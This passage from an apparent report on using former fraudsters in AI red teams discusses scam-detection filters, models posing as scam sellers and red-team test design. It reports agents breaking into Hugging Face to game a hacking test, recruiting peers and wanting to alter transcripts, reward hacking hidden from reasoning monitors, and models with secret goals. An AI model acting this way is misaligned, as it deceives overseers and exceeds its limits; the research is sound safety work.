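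### Harmless messages in a harmful conversation

Gressel and colleagues also tested three content filters (programs that check messages for harmful material): Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. They used 250 synthetic romance-baiting conversations, each covering seven days of the hook and the line. The filters flagged 5, 47 and 4 of them respectively, but the researchers counted none of these as correct detections because every flag was for the wrong reason. For example, OpenAI's filter flagged an affectionate joke about awkwardness as harassment.

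Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of synthetic tax scams, which used urgent threats, so it can detect some kinds of fraud. But a scammer who asks about your day, remembers your sister's name and mentions a good investment makes no threats, and no single message is a reason to block them. The harm comes from the order and purpose of the messages, which a filter can't detect if it checks them one at a time.

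The score of zero was almost inevitable because the conversations ended before anyone asked for money, and the researchers counted a detection as correct only if the flagged message was a real sign of a scam. OpenAI's and Google's filters, which mainly screen for abusive language, missed the tax scams too. The test shows clearly why checking single messages fails, but it doesn't measure how often filters miss real scams, where workers may be clumsier or greedier.

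The language model GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations, and three human experts checked 40% of them. The researchers considered it unethical to send real victims' chats to outside companies. But anyone can download Llama Guard 3, so with the victims' permission the team could have run it on real chats without sending them anywhere.

Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, used mostly real material. They collected 150 ordinary conversations and 128 scam conversations, 110 of which came from public sources such as scam reports. A detector that judged each message separately caught 32 of the scams (25%), while one that kept a running summary of the conversation caught 126 (98%). In a separate collection of 83 romance frauds, the first detector caught 7% and the second caught 100%.

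How much of the conversation a detector is given matters more than how it stores the conversation. A detector caught 55.5% of the 128 scams when given only the last four messages and 82% when given the last 16. A model that read the whole transcript caught 96.9%, almost as many as the detector with the running summary.

A detector also has to leave innocent conversations alone. The collection of 83 romance frauds contained none, so a detector that called everything a scam would also have scored 100%. Adnan and colleagues' full system wrongly flagged four of the 150 ordinary conversations (2.7%). They then wrote 76 harmless conversations that began the way scams often do, such as with a text to a wrong number or a relative asking for money. The system wrongly flagged five of those (6.6%), including two of the ten wrong-number conversations. The 76 conversations covered eight types, but none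 was a genuine romance between two people who had met online. A red team should add that type, because it is the hardest to tell apart from romance-baiting.

Even a small false alarm rate can make most of a detector's warnings wrong when scams are rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a scam, and a detector catches 98% of scams and wrongly flags 2.7% of other conversations. In 100,000 conversations, it would catch 98 of the 100 scams and raise about 2,700 false alarms, so fewer than 4% of the conversations it flagged would be scams. That error rate might be acceptable for sending someone a private message to be careful, but not for closing accounts automatically.

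Reading whole conversations also takes more computation. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), a study of a gaming platform, recommends judging conversations instead of single messages but warns that the computation required could be unsustainable with millions of users. It suggests saving the slower checks for users whom ordinary filters have already caught several times. This makes sense for people who post abuse, but it would miss a romance-baiting scammer whose messages don't trigger those filters. Adnan and colleagues found that, in long romance frauds, a model that kept a summary had to process about 23 times less text than one that repeatedly reread the full history.

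The insiders' accounts also suggest that an AI company may never have the whole conversation. Workers pasted drafts into ChatGPT and copied the results into a messaging app. They moved promising targets to encrypted apps, and a different person later asked for the money. Workers sometimes pasted in a full chat history to get a reply, which would give the company much more information than a single translation request. Only the victim's phone receives every message, so a warning there may work better than any filter the AI company can build.

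### Tests on newer models

Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced both models that played the AI partner. Gressel and colleagues told Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2025 that their models would pose as humans and that filters missed the scams. The paper records no replies. No one appears to have repeated the seven-day trial with human participants and 2026 models.

The closest recent test is *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), a study from the security company F-Secure. Ten models, given ordinary instructions without a jailbreak, played a seller who offers free furniture online and asks for a delivery fee in advance. The same model played the buyer, as one of four characters ranging from trusting to guarded. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%).

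That figure isn't comparable to the 46% from the trial with people, because the simulated buyers had instructions to want the furniture, knew they were in a simulation and would pay once the seller met certain conditions. The result also depended on the buyer's character. When the seller went along with the task, guarded buyers paid in 21% of conversations, while the other three types paid in 87% to 92%. A red team that simulates only gullible victims will therefore overestimate how dangerous models are.

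The comparison between models is more informative, though Squire warns that a model's skill as a seller gets mixed up with its gullibility as a buyer:

| Model | Refused or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Agreed to payment on delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 13 of 120 | 99 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 of 120 | 90 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 120 | 78 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 of 120 | 25 | 88 |
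| Grok 4.7 | 120 of 120 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol Pro refused at almost the same rate, yet buyers lost money to Opus far less often. Opus usually kept talking but let the buyer pay when the furniture arrived. Squire therefore recommends scoring what happens to the other person's money rather than counting refusals. The same reasoning applies to the tests in the script above, which count details collected or tokens sent.

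Recognising the scam didn't always stop a model. Sellers showed signs of recognising it in 472 conversations, and in 133 of those the buyer still paid in advance. A safeguard that only checks whether a model can identify fraud would miss this failure.

The insiders' explanation was that trafficked workers were cheaper than AI, but the newer results cast doubt on how long that will hold. In Squire's test, four of the models cost less than half a cent for each payment they obtained, although most of those conversations ended after three or four turns. Weeks of courtship would cost more, and a scam operation may have other reasons to keep its workers. Still, a red team should calculate the current price of AI rather than rely on one someone remembers from 2024.

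### From one account to one test

The telemarketers' "reloaders" got previous victims to pay again. A red team could easily overlook reloading because it comes after the scam has apparently succeeded. The proposed procedure below turns it into a test, but nobody has tried it yet.

1. **Choose one track and one stage.** Here the track is telephone investment fraud, moved to text chat, and the stage is contact with a customer who has paid once and feels uneasy.
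2. **Write down the source of each step.** Include the grade of the evidence and the date. If nobody knows what happened at some point, leave a gap, because an invented step will soon look as solid as the rest.
3. **Mark what a model could do.** Separate what criminals say they already use AI for from what merely seems possible. In this example the model could write the follow-up messages, remember the customer's family and answer objections.
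4. **Choose a harmless stand-in.** Let a second model play the customer, with invented details and tokens that have no value. Use the same model as the customer in every test, so that a change in the score comes from the model being tested.
5. **Make the stand-in believable.** In nine of Squire's conversations, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an obviously fake payment address as a sign that it was in a test. A model that spots the test may behave better than it would with a real customer.
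6. **Decide what to count before starting.** Record whether the customer sends more tokens, what personal details they give away, and whether the model refuses, warns them or offers a refund. Have two people label a sample of conversations without knowing which model produced them.
7. **Add an honest twin.** Run the same conversation for a genuine business contacting a past customer. If a safeguard blocks both equally often, it is reacting to sales talk and not to fraud.
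8. **Vary how openly the request describes the crime.** Mai and colleagues found that innocent-sounding requests raised scores for usable material by an average of 0.86 points on a six-point scale, compared with openly criminal ones. Testing only the open version would make a model look safer than it is.
9. **Run enough conversations.** With 30 conversations and a result of 60%, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 370.
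10. **Repeat the test on each new model.** Keep some versions private, because a model that has seen the published test in its training data may recognise it. Go back to the adviser, or to someone with more recent experience, when the fraud itself seems to have changed.

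## Applying knowledge of manipulation to a model's own conduct

An alignment red team looks for deception by the model itself. It has no scammer to imitate, so it's less obvious what a former manipulator could add. A former manipulator might recognise when a model builds trust in stages or misleads with true statements, and might help design situations that tempt someone in a position of trust. Nobody appears to have tried any of this, so the case for it depends on how closely a model's conduct resembles a con artist's.

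### Trust built up in stages

The linguist David Maurer became interested in con men because of their slang, and his book *The Big Con* (1940) is probably the best-known description of how they worked. One con man finds a wealthy victim, the "mark", wins his confidence and steers him to a partner, who explains a dishonest way to make money. The mark tries it and receives a real profit, which con men called the "convincer". The two men then work out how much money he can raise and send him home to get it.

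Most of these steps look harmless or even generous on their own, like the friendly messages in romance-baiting. Someone who used to work this way might read a long conversation with a model and notice an early favour that makes a later request hard to refuse.

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a hacking test. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a study of the agents' messages by the nonprofit evaluator METR, some agents acted as recruiters. They looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that gave the group information but risked ruining those agents' own results. One recruiter told its target that it had no score left to lose, that the experiment could save hundreds of others, and that it should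 honour its commitment.

The choice of target and the appeal to a promise resemble a con man's methods. But in Maurer's cons the persuader knows the truth, while the recruiter probably believed what it wrote. The target had already seen the answer to its test improperly, and the agents thought that a scoring program would disqualify it for that. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the target did have a score to lose, but nothing suggests that the recruiter knew this.

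The analogy also assumes that early steps serve later ones. A con man knows from the start how the con should end. A model may be friendly at first because its developers trained it to be pleasant to everyone, and a bad request later may have a separate cause. A reader who knows the ending will easily see preparation where there was none. To guard against this, the team can cut transcripts off before the ending, mix them with ordinary ones, and ask the adviser which will go wrong. It can also run the same conversation with a model that has nothing to gain. If that model is just as friendly, the friendliness isn't evidence of a plan.

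### True statements that mislead

The convincer misled the mark even though the profit was real. The sociologist Erving Goffman's *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959) describes the verbal equivalent, in which people use hints, ambiguity and omissions to profit from a lie without technically telling one. A coding agent could do this by running three of a program's 40 tests and reporting that "all the tests I ran passed".

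Goffman had written about con men directly in *On Cooling the Mark Out* (1952). After the theft, one of the gang may stay behind to console the victim, so that he accepts the loss and doesn't go to the police. A model caught breaking a rule may likewise apologize graciously and admit part of what it did, so that the tester stops asking questions. An adviser who has calmed angry victims might be quicker than an engineer to ask what the apology left out. But Goffman took much of his terminology from Maurer, so the two count as little more than one source on how con men worked.

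To call an omission misleading, the team has to show that the model had the missing fact and that leaving it out served some purpose. The team can show the first more easily for a model than for a person, because the transcript records which files the model opened. Purpose is harder to show, because developers also train models to be brief. The team could test for it by giving the model ten facts that make its work look good and ten that make it look bad, then asking for a short report. If the model leaves out six of each, it is probably just being brief, but brevity wouldn't explain leaving out two favorable facts and nine unfavorable ones.

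An adviser who learned to spot lies by listening to nervous people may also miss a model's lies. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) found that people and a language model alter deceptive statements in different ways. The model made larger changes and almost exclusively used wording that signalled truth. The people had a working sense of how deception sounds but couldn't explain it when asked, as is usual with tacit knowledge.

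### A test with 10,101 people

AI developers have begun to test for manipulation without such advisers. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four areas of possible severe risk, along with biological and other weapons, cybersecurity, and AI research itself. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the company measures it. The paper reports nine experiments in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, personal finance and health.

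Participants gave an opinion, for example on a policy or on how to split an investment between two funds. Some then read information cards that favoured one side. The others talked with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, without knowing that it had instructions to argue for one side. One version of the instructions required specific manipulative techniques, while the other prohibited inventing misinformation or deceiving anyone. Afterwards participants gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for example by giving up part of their bonus.

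Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight techniques: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning a group, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the tested model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. A model can therefore manipulate without being told to, but these results don't show how often it does so without a hidden goal.

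Using more than three times as many manipulative replies made no detectable difference to the outcome. On public policy, both versions of the model changed opinions more than the cards did, but neither did better than the other. In finance, the openly manipulative version was better at strengthening opinions that people already held, and in health it was better at reversing them. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of success also counts people who changed their minds because of a good argument.

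The techniques that looked manipulative weren't reliably the ones that changed minds, so a former manipulator hired to mark suspicious sentences may not find the ones that persuade people. The results in India also differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so an adviser who defrauded Americans may know little about what persuades people elsewhere.

Akbulut and colleagues chose the eight techniques from an earlier research taxonomy after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. They don't mention consulting anyone who had manipulated people for a living. The list leaves out trust built up over time and statements that are true but misleading, which are the gaps an adviser with that experience would be most likely to notice. The conversations could be as short as five exchanges, which left little time to build trust. Filling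 these gaps would require longer conversations and a judge that compares each reply with the information the model had.

### Temptation and trusted agents

Cressey's embezzlers stole to solve problems they kept secret. Someone who has done the same could suggest tempting situations for an AI agent, such as one where it can't reach a target honestly and its supervisor looks only at the total.

Testers already build such situations, as OpenAI did when it planted decoy flags for GPT-6 Astra. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's model didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) puts little weight on staged demonstrations. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits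 to finish or appear to finish. However, METR knew of no agent outside artificial scenarios that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

The hacking test behind the Hugging Face attack unintentionally created a strong temptation to cheat. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into in the required way. Agents that got an impossible task started looking for ways to cheat, and some of them found one another. A former embezzler might well have predicted that a target nobody can meet honestly would cause trouble.

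A model's dispositions come from training. It has no debts to hide and hasn't spent years as an honest employee before giving in to pressure, which weakens the analogy's assumption that pressure affects a model as it affects a person. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. An adviser can't contribute much to that question because a fraudster's experience doesn't include anything like a training run.

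It is possible to test whether secrecy matters to a model as it did to Cressey's prisoners. Suppose an agent has to balance a charity's accounts, and the team runs each version of the task 100 times. These results are invented:

| | Supervisor checks only the total | Supervisor checks every receipt |
|---|---|---|
| All receipts present | 0 invented receipts | 0 invented receipts |
| One receipt missing | 12 invented receipts | 11 invented receipts |

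An embezzler would probably behave far better under full checks. This model behaves almost the same, so its problem looks more like a habit of completing the task by any means than like theft from an inattentive employer. The adviser would have suggested a useful scenario but misunderstood why the model behaved as it did.

Models can also notice that a scenario is staged, and they won't necessarily behave well when they do. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* cites evidence from Anthropic that Claude misbehaves less when it states that it is being tested, but also reports that Google's Gemini models sometimes act unethically even after reasoning clearly that a scenario is fictional. An adviser can help make a scenario believable, for example by pointing out that real supervisors rarely announce that they won't be checking.

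### When reasoning attracts a penalty

A model that has misbehaved is also a possible source of information about what happened, because it wrote out its reasoning at the time and can answer questions afterwards. But the threat of punishment can distort its account, as it can distort an offender's.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), contains evidence of this. During training, models sometimes earn a reward through shortcuts instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. In one small training run, a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning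 them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen the number fall from 89 to 80 and thought that the penalty was working.

In a comparable run, whatever gave out the penalties couldn't see the model's thoughts, and talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty was responsible. The run wasn't part of any model Google released, and a single small run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Dragan and Popa give it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

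Offenders also say less when an answer could be used against them, like the imprisoned robbers who mostly wouldn't discuss crimes they hadn't been caught for. The robbers keep quiet because they foresee a new charge, whereas a model needn't have foreseen anything, since training makes penalised output rarer. A similar remedy applies to both, which is to keep the account away from the people or systems that hand out punishment. Criminologists can promise this only up to a point, because a court may demand their notes, but a developer controls its own training and can keep the promise, provided the arrangement doesn't fail by accident as Google's did.

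### How METR inferred motives

METR has called for independent investigations into the "motives" behind serious misbehaviour by AI agents and into how training and deployment produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The article also repeats OpenAI's first explanation of the attack, that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, but METR reached a different conclusion a month later.

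Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from an unauthorised message board. They traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test's scoring worked, and their earlier conduct supports this. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, so they had little need to steal answers. They still held back, because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained improperly. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so anyone who knew the real rules and saw only the break-in would have struggled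 to explain it without the agents' reasoning, which showed their mistaken belief.

One leading agent's next actions offer weaker support. It had hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

The agents also recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. According to METR, they joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". This resembles loyalty to friends, one of the excuses Sykes and Matza described in offenders. One OpenAI researcher offered a simpler explanation, that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. A former gang member reading the transcripts might recognise the loyalty but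 overlook the possibility that it came from training.

The agents wanted to alter the records of their actions but didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but one possibility it raises is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning, so the agents had never learned to consider who might read it. That explanation would fit Google's result, though the two companies' models and circumstances differ.

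METR couldn't question the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. Three people also couldn't read more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind the remaining 5% or so of the agents, to analyse them. METR found that its analyses often adopted the viewpoint of the agent under review. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol was lying, but couldn't rule it out.

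As with opportunistic burglars, the percentage depended on the definition. A strict classifier found that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with transcripts. The figure was about 50% under looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of tampering with the scoring.

LessWrong commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that OpenAI had set the scope of the investigation and could redact the findings. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. One commenter worried that shutting the model down would teach future models not to get caught. This is speculation, but offender researchers would recognise the concern, because people who have seen others suffer for talking are less likely to talk.

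### Training a model to admit misconduct

Developers can reward disclosure instead of punishing it. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) did this in *Spilling the Beans* with 385 school-level questions. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer each question once correctly and once wrongly, and to say truthfully after each answer whether it was right. They then gave the model longer tasks with a second goal that it was told to keep secret. In one task, it had to arrange a business trip and book only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more.

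Without the special training, the model denied having a secret goal every time. After the training, its admissions identified the runs with a secret goal almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98 (a score of 1 means catching every case with no false alarms). It falsely admitted to a secret goal in at most 1% of the runs without one. Further questions drew out between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

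Starting with a multiple-choice question and moving gradually to open ones worked best, because the model tended to build on its earlier honest answer. The reverse order seems more sensible for a former fraudster. Questions about harm worked less well than questions about secret goals, partly because some of the goals weren't obviously harmful. Li and colleagues also suspect that training makes models reluctant to call themselves "harmful". Similarly, some telemarketers admitted what they did but denied that it was a crime.

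Writing the start of the model's answer was much less reliable. When the researchers began Claude Sonnet 4's answer with words that presupposed a secret goal, it completed the admission in full. But if the model also had an innocent cover story available, that story appeared in at least 97% of the answers, and the model revealed far fewer of the true details in three of the four tasks. Leading questions can similarly draw false answers from human interviewees.

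When the model admitted a secret goal in this experiment, it was revealing an instruction it had been given. The admission didn't show that it had followed the instruction, and in some tasks it often hadn't. The training also made the model less obedient in general. It followed its developer's instructions over a user's 61% of the time, down from 72%, so some of the candour may be disobedience to the order to keep quiet. The training didn't reduce misconduct, since the model pursued its secret goals as successfully as before. Li and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for goals that a model acquires in training, which it may be unable to describe.

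Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) worked on that harder problem in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*. They trained a small add-on that gets a model to describe behaviour it learned in training, such as giving harmful advice only on a particular topic. The add-on detected all seven behaviours tested. An earlier method missed some of them, and in those cases it consistently reported behaviours that the model didn't have. The add-on still produced roughly half as many of these false reports, so a model's self-report needs corroboration.

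Neither research team describes help from people with experience of manipulation. Li and colleagues took the secret goals from two existing collections of tests. An experienced liar could probably have suggested better cover stories, including ones that admit to something minor.

| Evidence about a model | What it can support | What could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written at the time | Which facts and aims came up before the act | Training that penalised such reasoning |
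| Answers to later questions | Whether the model discloses what it knows | Leading questions, cover stories and invented details |
| Record of actions | What the model did | Missing or altered entries |
| A rerun with one thing changed | Whether that thing affected the conduct | The model may notice the test |

### Treating models like people

Words such as "motive", "confession" and "loyalty" may lead a red team to imagine a person inside the model, and a former manipulator, who is skilled at reading people, may be especially likely to do so. A sentence in a model's reasoning that sounds guilty might only reflect how people write in its training data. The transcripts that METR quotes often contain excited language, but METR didn't study emotional language systematically, and the words alone can't show that the agents felt anything.

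A red team can use the word "motive" without assuming any feelings, if it says what change in the situation should stop the conduct. If the agents attacked Hugging Face because they expected a scorer to read their transcripts, agents that know no scorer will do so should mostly submit their improper answers and not attack Hugging Face. A red team could run that test on any model it can access, and the result wouldn't depend on whether models have minds. Checking an account against independent records doesn't depend on that either.

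The objection still applies to counting witnesses. Most of the agents in the attack were copies of one model reading one message board, so they count as little more than one source, however many of them gave the same reason. Li and colleagues asked each set of questions ten times and kept the details that appeared in at least half of the answers. This removes random errors, but a model with a consistent cover story would give the same false answer all ten times.

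## Measuring whether former offenders improve a red team

A list of the failures that former offenders found can't show whether hiring them for a red team was worthwhile, because professional testers might have found the same failures for less money. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the two groups. The closest evidence comes from red teams that recruited other kinds of people for their experience.

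### What testers' backgrounds change

Personal experience gives people ideas for attacks. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul tried to get chatbots to express the prejudice that such graduates face. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a competitive neighbourhood usually wanted tutors from prestigious universities. The tutor asked the model to play a parent who interviews a graduate of a regional university and then belittles the graduate to a friend. An engineer who had studied in Seoul might not have thought of that scenario.

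The group made 82 attempts and counted 52 as successful. But the participants rated their own attempts, and no other group tried the same task, so people without their background might have done just as well. Participants' distress also rose during the 45-minute task, and five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support.

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) used stricter judging. Eighty clinicians, students and technical staff wrote 376 prompts, and six medically trained reviewers rechecked the answers. About 20% of the answers were inappropriate. That figure combines all participants, so it can't show whether the clinicians found more problems than the technical staff.

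Skill with AI may matter as much as knowledge of the subject. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a hacking contest that allowed participants to use AI. Some who rated their hacking expertise low and their AI expertise high still scored high. Of the three who had at least intermediate hacking expertise but little AI expertise, two solved at most one challenge. This is a tiny sample, but a former fraudster who has rarely used a chatbot could also do badly for lack of AI skill.

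A cheaper option is to have an AI pretend to be the expert. In *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrote attack prompts in the character of, for example, a political strategist or a yoga instructor. The rewritten prompts succeeded more often than those from an established automated method and stayed varied, although the gain depended on the character. Deng and colleagues warn that such characters only approximate real people's perspectives. A model's portrayal of a fraudster presumably draws on news stories, films and memoirs.

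### A fair trial

The trial proposed here compares former fraudsters, professional red teamers and lay people with neither background. The lay group serves the same purpose as the people who had never burgled a house in the three-group burglary experiment. If former fraudsters beat the professionals but lay people do too, the advantage probably comes from being an outsider and has little to do with fraud. Lay people could well beat the professionals. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that members of the public can reveal failures that experts don't anticipate, though it doesn't test the idea.

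Everyone should get the same number of hours, the same tools and the same version of the model. The version matters because newer models can fail where older ones didn't. In the medical exercise, 81 of the 376 prompts got acceptable answers from GPT-3.5 but an inappropriate answer from at least one later model. If a developer updates its model during the trial, the team should start again.

To match people on AI skill, the team can give every candidate a harmless test, such as getting a model to keep up a fictional character for 20 messages, and then form sets of three people with similar scores, one from each group. Everyone also needs a practice session on a type of fraud that isn't in the trial. Most of the Korean participants struggled until their first success and then improved quickly, so a short trial without practice would partly measure who learned fastest.

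The groups also need identical instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 22,500 simulated attacks, changing only the instructions and keeping the attacking model and its method the same. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The instructions came from only five templates, which also differed in other ways, and no humans took part, so the effect on people may be larger or smaller. Still, if a team gives its former fraudsters a friendly chat full of examples and its professionals a policy document, the instructions alone could make one group do better than the other.

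Judges shouldn't know who found each failure. Slang or spelling could reveal who the tester was, so someone outside the trial should rewrite every finding in a standard form that covers the request, the model's answer and how a scammer could use it. At the end, the judges can guess which group each finding came from. If the groups submitted similar numbers of findings and the judges are right much more than a third of the time, the rewriting didn't hide the source.

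The judges' backgrounds also matter. Kim and colleagues cite research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders did. The same panel should therefore score all three groups' findings and include at least one fraud investigator.

Researchers can't randomly assign people to have been fraudsters, so even in a careful version of this trial, the groups may also differ in age, education or sales experience. Recruiting some honest salespeople for the lay group would help separate skill at fraud from skill at persuasion.

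A company with enough staff could run a more useful experiment by randomly choosing which of its professional teams get a former fraudster and which get an extra professional. This is closer to the decision the company faces. A third set of teams could get only written notes from interviews with the fraudsters. If those teams do as well as the teams with a fraudster, the company can rely on interviews instead of adding fraudsters to its teams.

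Few companies could recruit enough people to draw firm conclusions about former fraudsters in general. If testers' totals typically differ from their group's average by three failures, a company would need about 36 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two failures between the groups' averages. But a company with two former fraudsters can find out whether those two are useful, which may be all it needs to know.

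### What to count

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores automated testers on distinct failures found per unit of time, range of threats covered, severity, false positives, reproducibility and novelty. A trial with people can use fewer of these measures, but it also has to measure realism and cost.

| Outcome | Definition for the trial |
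|---|---|
| Distinct valid failures | The model gives help that both judges call harmful, and does so again in at least three of ten fresh attempts. Two findings count as one if they involve the same stage of the fraud and the same kind of help. |
| Severity | From 1 (saves a scammer a few minutes) to 4 (gets money or personal data with no further human work). |
| Realism | Whether a scammer would plausibly do this, and whether it improves on what scammers already use. Fraud investigators decide, together with former offenders who aren't in the trial. |
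| Cost | All spending on pay, vetting, legal advice, staff time and aftercare, divided by the number of distinct valid failures. |

The three-in-ten rule would exclude a rare but disastrous failure, so the team should run more attempts on any failure with a severity of 4 before rejecting it.

The number or percentage of successful attacks is much easier to collect, but it can reward repetition over variety. Someone who finds one trick and uses it 60 times will score higher than someone who finds nine tricks and uses each once. Contests can encourage this. The contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) awarded its $171,800 in prizes partly for the total number of successful attacks. *RedTopic* (2025) found a similar pattern in automated red teaming, where existing methods with higher success rates covered a narrower range of topics.

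Success rates also depend on how many tries count as one attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported a success rate of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. The first method had 392 answers per request to choose from, while the second had one. A request that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. For the same reason, a lay person who keeps pressing "regenerate" could look like an expert.

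Errors in judging can also create a difference. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time, and an automated judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The judge misses more failures in one system and raises more false alarms in the other, so it reports failure rates of 46% and 60%. In a trial of testers, a judge that had mostly seen technical jailbreaks might miss failures in a former fraudster's polite, friendly conversations. The team should have people check a sample of the automated judge's decisions for each group separately.

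*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a tester with a high success rate can also be poor at telling a safe model from an unsafe one. Suppose a tester succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the tester fails against a new model, the odds that it is safe rise ninefold. If the tester instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, a failure raises those odds only 1.5 times. A former fraudster who succeeds against every model may therefore be good at finding problems but poor at checking whether a fix has worked.

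None of these objections applies to one well-documented failure. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red teaming can provide an "existence proof" that a system can misbehave, which requires no comparison.

### Estimating what both groups missed

Suppose the former offenders find 24 distinct failures, the professionals find 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Together the groups have found 24 + 30 − 12 = 42 distinct failures. The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many failures neither group found. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations, by marking some fish, putting them back and counting how many in the next catch have marks.

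The professionals found 12 of the former offenders' 24 failures, which is half. If they found half of all the failures there are, their 30 must be half the total:

estimated total = 24 × 30 ÷ 12 = 60

That leaves 60 − 42 = 18 failures that nobody has seen. With numbers this small, a standard approximate 95% range for the total runs from 42 to 75, so the number unseen could be from 0 to 33.

The estimate assumes that the model doesn't change during the trial, that the groups don't exchange tips and that the judges can tell when two people have found the same failure. If the judges overlooked four of the 12 matches, the estimate would rise to 24 × 30 ÷ 8 = 90. It also assumes that failures that are easy for one group to find aren't especially easy for the other. This last assumption is the least realistic, and the estimate is too low when it is wrong.

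In this invented example, the model really has 100 failures, of which 30 are easy to find:

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in the model | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Found by former offenders | 17 | 7 | 24 |
| Found by professionals | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Found by both | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Overlap estimate | 31 | 70 | 60 |

Both groups found more than half of the easy failures and few of the hard ones. Most of the overlap therefore comes from the easy failures, and the combined estimate is 60 failures when there are actually 100. The team would think it had missed 18 failures when it had missed 58.

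Estimating the easy and hard failures separately gives almost the right answer here, and judges might be able to sort failures by how many messages each one took. But the estimate for hard failures depends on only one failure that both groups found. If they had both found two, the estimate would be 35 instead of 70.

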